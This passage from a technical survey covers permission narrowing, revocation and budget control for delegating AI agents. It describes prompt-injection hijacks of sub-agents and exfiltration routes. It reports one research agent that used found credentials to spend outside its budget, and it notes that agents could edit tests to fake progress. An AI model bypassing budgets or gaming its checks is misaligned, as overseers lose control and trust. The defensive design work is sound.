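| Test writer | Read, write, run and install, on the repository, test server and a public code library | Read, write and run, on the repository and test server |
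| Test-running tool | Read and run, on the test server and live shop | Read and run, on the test server |

The test writer's role allows it to install code from a public library, but the checkout agent can't do that, so on this job the test writer can't either. The tool's role allows access to the live shop because the shop's staff also use the tool to check the site. If the runtime checked only the tool's own permissions, a hijacked test writer could use the tool as a confused deputy to place thousands of fake orders.

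Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing systems make this mistake likely because they reduce the chain to one member, usually the most recent caller. OAuth, a common standard for programs that act on a user's behalf, lets a program exchange one access token for another as work moves down the chain. According to Tallam, the new token can carry permissions that an earlier member of the chain never had.

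Tallam applies the same rule to time. If the checkout agent has write access until 3 p.m., the test writer's access can end at 2 p.m. but not at 4 p.m. The calculation uses the permissions each agent held when it delegated the work, so if the owner revokes the checkout agent's write access at 1 p.m., the test writer doesn't automatically lose its own. The runtime has to revoke that access separately.

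### Who calculates the permissions

The checkout agent shouldn't calculate the test writer's permissions itself, because a planted comment could mislead it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore gives the calculation to software outside the model. In *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent can start a sub-agent only through a trusted kernel, which checks the requested permissions against the parent's.

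Credentials also need to be checked on the tool's side, since a hijacked agent might present one it has altered. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gateway in front of the tools. When a sub-agent presents its token, the gateway works back through the delegation chain. At each hop it verifies the signature, confirms that the hop didn't widen the permission and checks for revocation. It then checks that the trusted policy engine signed the first token. The gateway never reuses an earlier result, and checking a three-level chain takes about 0.15 milliseconds.

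These designs handle excessive requests differently. Muruaga's runtime trims the request to the intersection, so the sub-agent can start but may find halfway through that it lacks a permission it needs. *AGENTCAP* and *AGENTKERNEL* reject the request, so the parent learns immediately that its plan won't work. Zou and colleagues require the child's permissions to be a strict subset of the parent's. Taken literally, this would prevent an agent with a single read permission from delegating any reading. *AGENTCAP* lets a child keep the same action and resource but requires it to have less remaining delegation depth.

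### What current frameworks leave out

Many agents in use don't narrow permissions when they delegate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project's folder whenever its parent could. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, passes on only the rules that forbid the parent from doing something, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). If the parent lacks a permission but no rule forbids it, the inherited rules don't stop the sub-agent from having it.

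Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, drew up eight requirements for safe delegation and compared four popular frameworks with them. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, met none. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better:

| Requirement | MCP by default |
|---|---|
| Trace each permission back to a person | Partly |
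| Only narrow permissions at each hop | No |
| Tie a credential to its holder, so that a thief can't use it | Partly |
| Issue credentials that expire quickly | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly |
| Revoke permissions promptly | Partly |
| Keep a log that shows tampering | No |
| Decide outside the model | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent to assess LangGraph and read the code or specification for the others. Some of the MCP entries are debatable, since in another table in the paper they give MCP no credit for replacing keys or for revocation. Both tables show that MCP doesn't narrow permissions at each hop. None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so a developer who uses one has to add these controls.

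Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, a company that sells such controls. They also built a small broker that checks every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent with an ordinary unrestricted credential could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated company. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average. The size of that reduction depends on how large they made the company and how small they made the tasks. The more useful result is that the average with the broker stays the same as the company grows. They haven't yet tried the broker inside any of the frameworks or with a live model.

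Narrowing permissions at every delegation isn't an established standard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as an intuition that a few early proposals share.

### Scope and ceilings in Bounded Agents

Muruaga describes what an agent may do, its scope, with four lists: resources (R), types of action (A), classes of data (D) and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the runtime combines the sender's scope with the limits of the receiver's role:

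(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means only the items in both lists, and ∪ means everything in either. Permissions can therefore only shrink as work is delegated, while prohibitions accumulate and agents further down the chain can't remove them.

Listing permitted actions and resources separately can grant more than the owner meant. In the shop, the checkout agent may write, and its resources include the order records, so it may change those records even if it only needs to read them. The owner can prevent this by stating which actions apply to which resources in the intent, a description of the job that the owner supplies before the session starts. The runtime checks every action against both the intent and the scope.

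Each agent also has six ceilings:

| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents may hand work on |
| Cumulative blast radius | Total estimated damage, with each resource scored from 0 to 1 |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo |
| Sensitivity | How sensitive the data may be |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining work across separate areas, such as code and payments |
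| Compute cost | What the agent's processing may cost |

The runtime sets the ceilings at the start of the session, and agents can't negotiate them. A sub-agent's ceilings can be equal to or lower than its parent's. Muruaga suggests setting each sub-agent's blast-radius ceiling to 70% of its parent's by default.

### Why reachable damage can't grow along a chain

Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than its parent could. A resource is within an agent's reach if it is in the agent's scope and

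damage score ≤ ceiling − damage already counted

Suppose the checkout agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8. The test writer has a ceiling of 0.7 and inherits the 0.2, which leaves 0.5. Muruaga scores a customer's personal record at 0.72 and a shared team document at 0.40. If both are in scope, the checkout agent can access either, but the test writer can access only the document.

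The proof compares the child with its parent on both conditions. Every resource on the child's list is also on the parent's. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's and its count of past damage is no lower, so its remaining allowance is no larger. Any resource that meets both conditions for the child must also meet them for the parent, and the same argument applies to each further delegation.

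This holds only if the runtime keeps updating the child's count. If it copied the 0.2 only once, the checkout agent could use another 0.7 and have 0.1 left while the test writer still had 0.5.

The proof covers one delegation chain at a time, and Muruaga gives no rule for counting the use of parallel siblings together. Suppose the checkout agent, which has used 0.2 itself, starts three sub-agents and each changes a document scored at 0.40. Each sub-agent's count rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is below its ceiling of 0.7, but the three changes bring the total to 1.4, above the owner's limit of 1.0. This can happen even when every hop narrows permissions correctly, because narrowing doesn't limit totals. The runtime could fix this by also adding each child's use to its parent's count and passing the new count down to the other children.

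*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, applies the conservation rule to sibling sub-agents. A parent must fund each child's allowance from its own balance before the runtime registers the child. This works only if every program that can spend the money uses the same central record. Schrock says that a system without a shared record should guarantee only a separate limit for each program.

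### Forbidden combinations of actions

Two permitted actions can cause harm together. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential document and to send an email outside the company, but doing both can leak the document. Muruaga's runtime keeps a history of the types of action taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. All sub-agents in the session share this history, so if one has read the document, another can't send the email.

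An attacker might avoid the pair by adding a step. For example, an agent could read a document, write the contents to another file and then send that file to an internal address. The runtime therefore also keeps a list of longer sequences and refuses the last step of a sequence even if the agent did other things in between.

Muruaga proves that these checks prevent every outcome the list covers. Any series of actions that produced one of these outcomes would have to include both actions of a forbidden pair. When an agent requested the second action, the first would already be in the history, so the runtime would refuse the request.

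This argument requires a complete list that doesn't change during the session. It also requires serialised admission, meaning the runtime decides on one request at a time. Otherwise, one sub-agent's request to read and another's request to send could both pass at the same moment, just as two agents could both reserve the last $3 of a shared budget. The actions themselves may overlap, provided the runtime records each decision before making the next. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a system with several gateways that check requests independently. It also doesn't cover an attacker who reads in one session and sends in another, which Muruaga's runtime allows.

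The runtime lifts its ban on a pair of actions for the session when the owner's stated intent includes both. For example, if the job is to read order records and email the affected customers, the agent may do both. A planted instruction might then get the agent to email the records to an attacker. Muruaga leaves other software to check individual arguments, such as the email address.

*AGENTCAP* does check them. Its policy can protect an argument such as the recipient of a payment, and the gate then rejects a value that came only from untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, this and the system's other checks reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 0% for GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% for the older GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao hadn't protected. The checks also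 lowered the two models' success rates on tasks without attacks, by 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively.

### Testing Bounded Agents

Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 instances, though two of the groups below draw on the same AgentDojo tasks. Like AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench are public collections of attacks on agents.

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2 to 8 hops | 99 | The runtime made the expected decision in all 99 |
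| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Data theft fell from 100% to 0%, and direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 15% |
| AgentDojo with inserted attacks | 609 | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0% |
| AgentDojo task success | 949 | Success fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
| Muruaga's own test cases | 43 | The runtime blocked 23 of 24 attacks and allowed 19 permitted cases |

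In the 609 AgentDojo cases, Muruaga had the test software insert the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This way, the model's resistance to planted instructions couldn't make the runtime look better than it was. The 75–100% range covers the different kinds of data theft across four domains with the runtime's checks off.

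The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, such as deleting files, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed something, such as a calendar. The intent check produced most of these reductions. It can't distinguish an attack from the assigned task when both involve the same type of action, which explains 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded. In 12 of those 14, the attacker created a calendar event during a task that also involved writing. The other four successful attacks were deletions that would have completed a pair missing from Muruaga's list.

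When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the InjecAgent list, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action and the list forbids only combinations.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. Task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the runtime refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when Muruaga simulated a person who approved them. Under the stricter setting, success fell most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

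Most of these tests provide little evidence about delegation, because the three public benchmarks test how an agent uses tools. The main evidence comes from the 99 chain scenarios, which Muruaga wrote to check that the program follows its own rules. None of them measures how often real sub-agents would fail because their permissions were too narrow.

### DelegateGuard's capability table

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, concentrate on where delegated agents may send data. Their example is an agent that summarises a confidential contract and gives the formatting to a worker. The runtime keeps a table with an entry for each capability:

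| Field | Main agent | Formatting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Summarise the contract / format |
| Data | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |
| Parent | The user's original grant | The main agent's capability |
| Revoked | No | No |

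Each entry also lists its holder and the number of further delegations allowed. A child's entry may narrow any field but never widen one. If a hidden clause in the contract tells the worker to send the text to an outside web address, the runtime blocks the request because that address isn't among the worker's destinations. The main agent can't create a worker with that destination either, because it doesn't have it.

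Purposes form a hierarchy. The worker's purpose must be the same as the main agent's or a subdivision of it, and everything the worker does must fall within the worker's purpose. A hijacked worker can state a false purpose, but it can still use only the data, operations and destinations in its entry.

The runtime blocked all 45 attacks in a basic test and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this only as a check that the program works as specified, because each attack broke a stated rule. In a harder test, agents exchanged messages over several turns and could retry after a refusal. Attacks leaked data in 38 of 45 runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

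All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read. A hijacked agent could put the secret in that comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent this if it ignores the content and length of what an agent sends. Such a monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains the secret, so it must allow both or block both. In another test, a monitor that read the content and blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but the agents completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks.

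A plain list of allowed destinations reduced leaks in that test from 73% to 20%, as much as DelegateGuard did. But DelegateGuard's capability table blocked ten other cases that the list allowed. In five of these, a worker sent the wrong data to an allowed destination, and in the rest it acted after the user had cancelled the task. An organization that never cancels tasks and has only one kind of data might therefore do nearly as well with the simpler list.

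Both methods depend on someone writing the original grant correctly. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

### Revoking permissions down the tree

A worker may still be waiting in a queue when the owner cancels the job. DelegateGuard therefore marks the cancelled capability and all its descendants as revoked. It also checks every ancestor capability before each action, so a worker that starts an hour later can't do anything.

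*AGENTCAP* can revoke permissions without waiting for the owner. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused request or abnormal result reduces the score by 30%. The agent loses its write permissions after two such events, when the score is 0.39, and all its permissions after three, when it is 0.27. A confused but honest agent could also lose its permissions, although the legitimate request in each of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's 23 test configurations still went through.

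Revoking a whole branch is simple only if every agent has one parent. *VERA* (2026) points out that two agents, such as one for scheduling and one for billing, may both authorise the same specialist agent. If the owner cancels the scheduling job, the specialist should lose the permissions the scheduling agent gave it but keep the ones it needs for billing. The runtime therefore has to record which parent supplied each permission.

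Schrock instead makes the creator of a capability choose in advance between two kinds of revocation. With "cascade" revocation, the descendants can't make any new use of their permissions. With "direct" revocation, they keep what they have already received. The choice is part of the signed capability, so a sub-agent can't change it later.

An owner who only suspects a problem may not want to revoke permissions yet. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the permissions an agent has received from those it may currently use. If the checkout agent shows signs of a hijacking, the runtime can temporarily stop the test writer from changing code but still let it read. A sub-agent that reads a malicious page can also trigger restrictions on its parent's part of the job, while unrelated branches continue working. Khan and Syed illustrate the design with worked examples but haven't tested it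 on running agents.

Revocation also takes time to reach agents on other machines. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a child agent's credential soon stops working without regular proof that its parent is still active. Requiring proof more often shortens the time an orphaned agent can keep acting, but a brief network fault could then interrupt legitimate work.

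According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), cancelling every descendant can still miss a message, a reservation or a prepared change that an agent has already handed to another system. If the checkout agent has put a refund in the payment company's queue, the owner has to cancel the refund there as well.

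## Deciding on a request for more

An agent on a tight budget will sometimes run short partway through a job it could have finished. After 14 model calls, the checkout agent has used 322,000 of its 400,000 tokens, about 80%, and asks for another 200,000. The runtime should answer while some tokens remain, because an agent with none left can't write down what it has found, and a refusal would then lose that work.

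### What the request should contain

A request for more tokens is hard to judge from the number alone, so it should also explain what the tokens are for, how far the agent has got and what will happen if the request is refused.

| Part of the request | The checkout agent's version | What the runtime can check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 200,000 tokens | Past spending, and how many calls the amount would buy |
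| Purpose | Finish the fix and test it | Whether the current task covers this work |
| Progress | Cause found, 3 of 5 tests pass | The test results, by running the tests |
| If refused | The fix stays unfinished and some customers still pay twice | Whether the agent has saved its changes |

The last row matters because some refusals do much more harm than others. Stopping an agent that has already saved a usable draft loses little, but stopping this one leaves the fault in the shop unfixed.

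The runtime can't check an agent's claim to have found the cause of a problem, and a hijacked agent can give a convincing purpose for its request. The runtime should therefore keep the agent's account separate from its own records and mark that account as unchecked.

A runtime can decide some requests without considering their purpose. The agent may not need new tokens if a finished sub-agent has just returned some. If the agent's last several actions were identical, more tokens would probably prolong a loop. If the new total would exceed the owner's ceiling for the task, the runtime can't approve the request and has to escalate or refuse it.

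A sub-agent can send its request to its parent. The checkout agent has no parent, so its request goes either to a rule the owner wrote beforehand or directly to the owner.

### What the tokens would buy

The runtime can calculate the next call's input tokens from the length of the conversation. The checkout agent's next call will send 38,000 tokens, and each later call will send 2,000 more than the one before. Counting input alone, the 78,000 tokens left would cover two more calls, and the extra 200,000 would cover another four.

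The agent can make six calls with 278,000 tokens. Dividing by its average so far, 23,000 tokens per call, would wrongly give 12.

There may also be a cheaper way to do the same work. The agent could spend one call on summarising what it knows, then continue in a fresh conversation that starts at 10,000 tokens again:

| Way of making six more working calls | Tokens needed | Top-up needed |
|---|---|---|
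| Continue the same conversation | 258,000 | 180,000 |
| Summarise, then start afresh | 38,000 + 90,000 = 128,000 | 50,000 |

The second way needs a quarter of what the agent requested. It works only if the summary fits into the new conversation's first 10,000 tokens and includes everything important, since the agent would otherwise have to reread some files. The saving in money would also be smaller than the saving in tokens if the provider charges less for recently processed text.

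What the runtime can't calculate is how many more calls the repair needs. For that, it depends on the agent's estimate.

### How well agents estimate their own costs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how much more budget they need. They let each model work on a task without a budget limit and recorded how much each step used. Then they replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would use. The model had to give a range, or answer "impossible" if it no longer predicted success.

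The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In runs that succeeded, their ranges usually missed the true figure:

| Task | Budget | Ranges that contained the true figure, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 2,500 tokens | 8.8–46.4% |
| Search-R1, questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens | 0–36.5% |
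| SWE-bench, repairing faults in real software | 160 turns | 6.5–44.3% |
| Warehouse, managing stock for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space | 17.3–50.2% |

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models' estimates were too low more often than too high. An agent that asks for 200,000 tokens is therefore likely to ask for more later, and the owner should consider that second request before granting the first.

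Models that were better at a task were not much better at predicting its cost (the correlation was about 0.35). For example, Opus answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet gave better cost ranges. An owner can't assume that a stronger model's estimates are safer to rely on, though models newer than these five may have improved.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. The checkout agent has just reached that last fifth, so its claim that it can finish is weak evidence.

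An agent's statement that it can't finish deserves more weight. In runs that would have succeeded, the models answered "impossible" at only 2.2% to 6.6% of the steps. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first such answer would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were close to zero on Search-R1, where runs were too short for a warning to help. The savings figures also exclude the tokens used to ask the question at every step.

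On the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a simple calculation, the average spending per turn multiplied by the number of turns left. The models predicted storage space better in most cases, but for money the calculation often did about as well. However, the number of turns left is known in the warehouse task because it always has 12 turns, while a software repair has no fixed length. The agent could sensibly estimate the number of steps and leave the runtime to calculate their cost.

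Training helps with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the Sokoban puzzles. Its accuracy in predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its predicted ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one task kept little of the improvement on another. Records of an agent's earlier jobs for the same owner are probably a better guide. If the agent's past repairs typically took twice as many calls as it predicted, the runtime can double its next prediction.

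### Whether agents use a larger budget

Even if the estimate is correct, the agent may not use the extra budget well. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. They added a "Budget Tracker" that showed the agent, after every tool result, how many calls it had used and how many it had left.

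The tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but they all point the same way. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, show how its behaviour changed:

| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees its budget | Average searches | Correct answers | Cost per question |
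|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent did as well as it had with 100 calls and no tracker, and cost 31% less. But it cost 31% more than it had with the same limit and no tracker, because seeing the budget led it to use more of it. An owner who wants to save money therefore has to lower the limit as well as show it to the agent.

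Raising the call limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches. Agents that couldn't see their budget often stopped with most of their calls unused because they concluded that they had a good enough answer or were stuck. If the checkout agent hasn't been able to see its balance, showing it the balance may help, and the owner can try that before spending more.

The tracker also included advice on how to spend at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of the available budget. Liu and colleagues didn't test the numbers without the advice, so either could have caused the improvement. They also set every budget at the start, and an agent may behave differently when it receives more partway through.

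### A fixed budget

The simplest policy is to refuse every request for more. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used this policy for agents that do AI research. Each agent had to improve another model's score on one benchmark, by training the model or rewriting the software around it. It had $500 to spend on services such as training and evaluation.

The agent could look up its balance at any time but couldn't change it. Before each paid operation, the service checked that some budget remained. Afterwards, it recorded the cost in an itemised ledger that didn't rely on the agent's own reports. Once the budget ran out, the agent couldn't start any more paid operations, and any training in progress stopped.

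Over five benchmarks, each agent had $2,500 available. GPT-6 Sol spent $161.73 and Claude Opus 5.5 spent $2,083.50. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result and spent $1,910.39.

Meng and colleagues then ran two of the agents on two benchmarks with $1,000 each. Three of the four scores rose, two of them only slightly. The fourth fell, even though the agent spent $868.65 instead of $440.11. None of these runs used its full budget. Each case was run only once, so the differences could be due to luck, but there is no sign that the $500 budget had limited the agents' performance.

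With a fixed budget, the owner knows the largest possible bill in advance, and the agent gains nothing by arguing for more. Fixed budgets also suit experiments because they allow fair comparisons between agents. The limit still has to cover every way the agent can spend. One RSIGym agent found credentials that let it make model calls outside its budget.

The main argument against a fixed budget is that it doesn't reflect what the work is worth. Foster points out that an agent might reasonably use more resources for a valuable goal and fewer when its budget is tight. The shop loses money and goodwill every day the checkout fault continues, so refusing a small top-up to keep to the original figure could lose more than it saves. A fixed budget makes more sense for a job that the owner can easily run again the next day.

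### Approval by a person

The owner knows what the repair is worth, but reviewing the request takes the owner's time. At $3 per million tokens, the 200,000 that the agent wants would cost 60 cents. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, spending 40 seconds reading the request costs about 67 cents, which is more than the tokens.

People also stop reading carefully when they see many requests. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

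In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts in a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by another model blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a practice environment, with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The owner of a real shop might take more care. Still, constant prompts annoy real users, who start a quarter of their interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission prompts. Asking too often can therefore remove the protection the prompts were meant to give.

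One remedy is to ask users to approve larger pieces of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this difference may come from users correcting plans they dislike rather than noticing a danger, but it suggests that they read the plans.

A runtime can batch budget requests. If a checkout agent, a tracer and a test writer all run short of tokens within ten minutes of each other, the owner can receive one request with a total and a line for each agent. The runtime shouldn't add a deployment request to that batch, because the owner might approve it along with the tokens without considering it on its own merits. Batching also makes the first agent wait for the others, so the runtime may have to send an urgent request separately.

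The runtime can write the explanation from its own records instead of passing on whatever the agent wrote. For the checkout agent, it might read:

An agent has used 322,000 of its 400,000 tokens in 14 calls and is requesting 200,000 more, which would cost about $0.60. Three of five tests pass, up from one an hour ago. The extra tokens would allow about four more calls, but a fresh conversation would need only 50,000 tokens for the same work. If you refuse, the agent will save its changes and stop, leaving the fault in the shop. The agent's reason for the request, which is unchecked, is "I have found the cause and need to finish the fix."

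The owner can see at once that the agent is making progress and is asking for too much. If the message had contained only the last line, the owner would probably have approved the full 200,000. The runtime also has to keep these messages short. Foster recommends summarizing the goal, the current state, recent actions and pending decisions, since nobody can read the full record of a long run.

### Automatic grants within a range

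An owner can avoid most of these interruptions by setting a range beforehand. The checkout agent might start with 400,000 tokens and a ceiling of 500,000. The runtime then adds up to 50,000 at a time without asking the owner, if more tests pass than at the last top-up. At three in the morning, the agent could still get the 50,000 tokens for a fresh conversation. A request for the full 200,000 would go to the owner.

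The ceiling must apply to the total of all top-ups, or the agent could split a large request into several small ones. The owner should expect to pay up to the ceiling, because an agent that keeps making a little progress can reach it on every job. The range is too high if the owner would be unhappy with a bill for 500,000 tokens.

If an agent can edit the tests used to measure its progress, it can make more of them pass without fixing anything. The runtime should count only tests that the agent can't change, and leave the decision to a person if there are none.

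Some requests need more judgement than a numerical rule can provide. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three permission levels. The runtime allows read-only actions, such as searching files, and edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review and undo later. For most other actions, including shell commands and starting sub-agents, a separate model decides whether the user has authorised them.

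This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the model was also worse at catching overeager actions when it was given this material. A model that reviews budget requests could work the same way, using the owner's instructions and the runtime's figures but not the agent's argument.

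The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction, such as "Clean up the PR", as permission. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.)

Wrongly approving a new permission could let an agent delete someone's work, whereas wrongly approving 50,000 more tokens would cost about 15 cents. Automatic approval is therefore much easier to justify for small budget requests than for new permissions, and irreversible actions need a stricter rule. Top-ups can also influence what the agent asks for next, so there is reason to charge for requests or restrict how the agent may spend the extra money.

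### When a tool asks for model calls

Requests for more model use can also come from tools. In the Model Context Protocol, each tool runs on a server and the agent's application acts as its client. A feature called sampling lets the server request a model call through the client. For example, if the checkout agent looks up a page of the payment company's documentation, the documentation server could request a model call to summarise the page, and the shop's owner would pay for it.

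The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lets a server indicate a preference for a cheap, fast or highly capable model, but the client makes the final choice. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a request, and that clients limit how often servers send requests. The server can also include tools in its request and send a new request after each result, so one lookup can lead to a long series of model calls. Both sides should therefore limit the number of rounds.

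Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, has warned that a malicious server can use sampling to drain the owner's compute quota. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* makes such use easier to trace by letting a server ask for a model call only while it is handling a request from the client. A runtime can then count the model call against the budget of the tool call that caused it, and refuse the model call if none of that budget is left.

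The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling on July 28, 2026, so it still exists but new software shouldn't adopt it. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gave several reasons, including that few clients supported sampling, partly because proper support required building approval screens, model selection and tool loops. Sampling also gave attackers a route for prompt injection and data theft. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) sets the earliest possible removal at the first version released on or after July 28, 2027.

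The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement promises at least twelve more months of support for sampling. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide to the official Python toolkit, a server's separate sampling request now fails on any connection that uses the new version and works only on connections that use an older one.

Server developers can instead call a model provider directly. The server's operator then pays for the tokens, and the shop's runtime has no record of them. The shop's owner may still pay for them through the tool's price, so a cap on tool fees matters more than before.

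Alternatively, the server can reply that it needs further input and include a request for a model call. The client gets the answer from a model and repeats the original tool call with the answer attached. This gives the runtime a clear point at which to admit or refuse the request, because nothing more happens until the client repeats the call.

Servers can use the same method to ask the user a question. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, plans to use it to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. The user then gets the price from the company that will charge it and can still refuse without paying.

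### Refusing a request and stopping the work

A refusal should tell the agent whether the decision is final, how much budget it has left and what it can still do. Without this information, the agent may waste the rest of its budget repeating the request. For the checkout agent, the message could be: "Refused for this task. You have 78,000 tokens left. Save your changes and write a handover note. Do not ask again."

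When Claude Code refuses a call in auto mode, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not work around the block, so the agent can continue. This matters because even rare mistakes add up over a long job. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls at random, an agent that makes 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. If every refusal ended the run, more than half of such jobs would fail needlessly.

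The number of refusals needs a limit too. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If nobody can answer, it ends the process. A runtime could set similar limits for budget requests, with a lower session total, since an agent rarely has a good reason to ask for more tokens 20 times.

As Foster notes, stopping an agent may discard useful knowledge and half-finished plans, so the runtime should save the agent's state first. Ordinary code can do much of this without using tokens, by storing the changed files, the test results and the full conversation. It should put an unfinished fix on a separate branch of the repository, where nobody will deploy it by mistake.

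The agent still has to explain what the files mean. Liu and colleagues built a system for search agents in which a summary replaces the full record when the agent continues or changes direction. The summary lists the main steps, the findings, the reasons for any failures and suggestions for what to try next. A handover note for the checkout fault needs the same information, especially the failed attempts, which the next agent would otherwise repeat.

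The runtime has to reserve enough budget for the handover note, and the amount grows with the conversation. At the start of the job, a closing call would have sent 10,000 tokens. It would send 38,000 now, or 40,000 if the agent made one more working call first. That extra call would leave exactly 40,000 tokens, enough to send the conversation but not to receive an answer. So if the runtime refuses the request, the agent has to use its next call for the handover note.

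The full shutdown could go like this:

1. The runtime stops starting new work but lets calls already in progress finish and settle.
2. It saves the files, test results and conversation.
3. The agent writes its handover note.
4. The runtime stops all sub-agents, returns their unused tokens and shuts down any test servers that would keep costing money.
5. It withdraws the agent's permissions and tells the owner where the work is.

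Some operations, such as moving customer records to a new database, shouldn't stop halfway. Before the agent begins one, the runtime should check that the remaining budget covers every step, including the steps to reverse it if something goes wrong. If the budget is too small, the runtime should refuse the first step.

If the owner later pays for more tokens, a new agent can start from the handover note. The runtime should give it fresh permissions instead of restoring the old ones, because the owner may have changed the rules since. It should rerun the tests before the agent writes any code, since someone may already have repaired the checkout.

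## When requests change the budget

A request for more can change the limit that the runtime applies to the next request. If the owner gives the checkout agent 50,000 more tokens, the runtime will judge its later requests against a larger budget. If the owner refuses, the agent has still used tokens to ask. Requests can affect a budget in at least six ways:

| What happens | In the checkout task | Effect on the budget |
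|---|---|---|
| Asking uses resources | The agent spends a model call on repeating a request | Less is left |
| Repetition raises the price | The fifth request in an hour costs more than the first | The same budget buys less |
| Approval adds money | The owner grants 50,000 tokens | The limit rises for this job |
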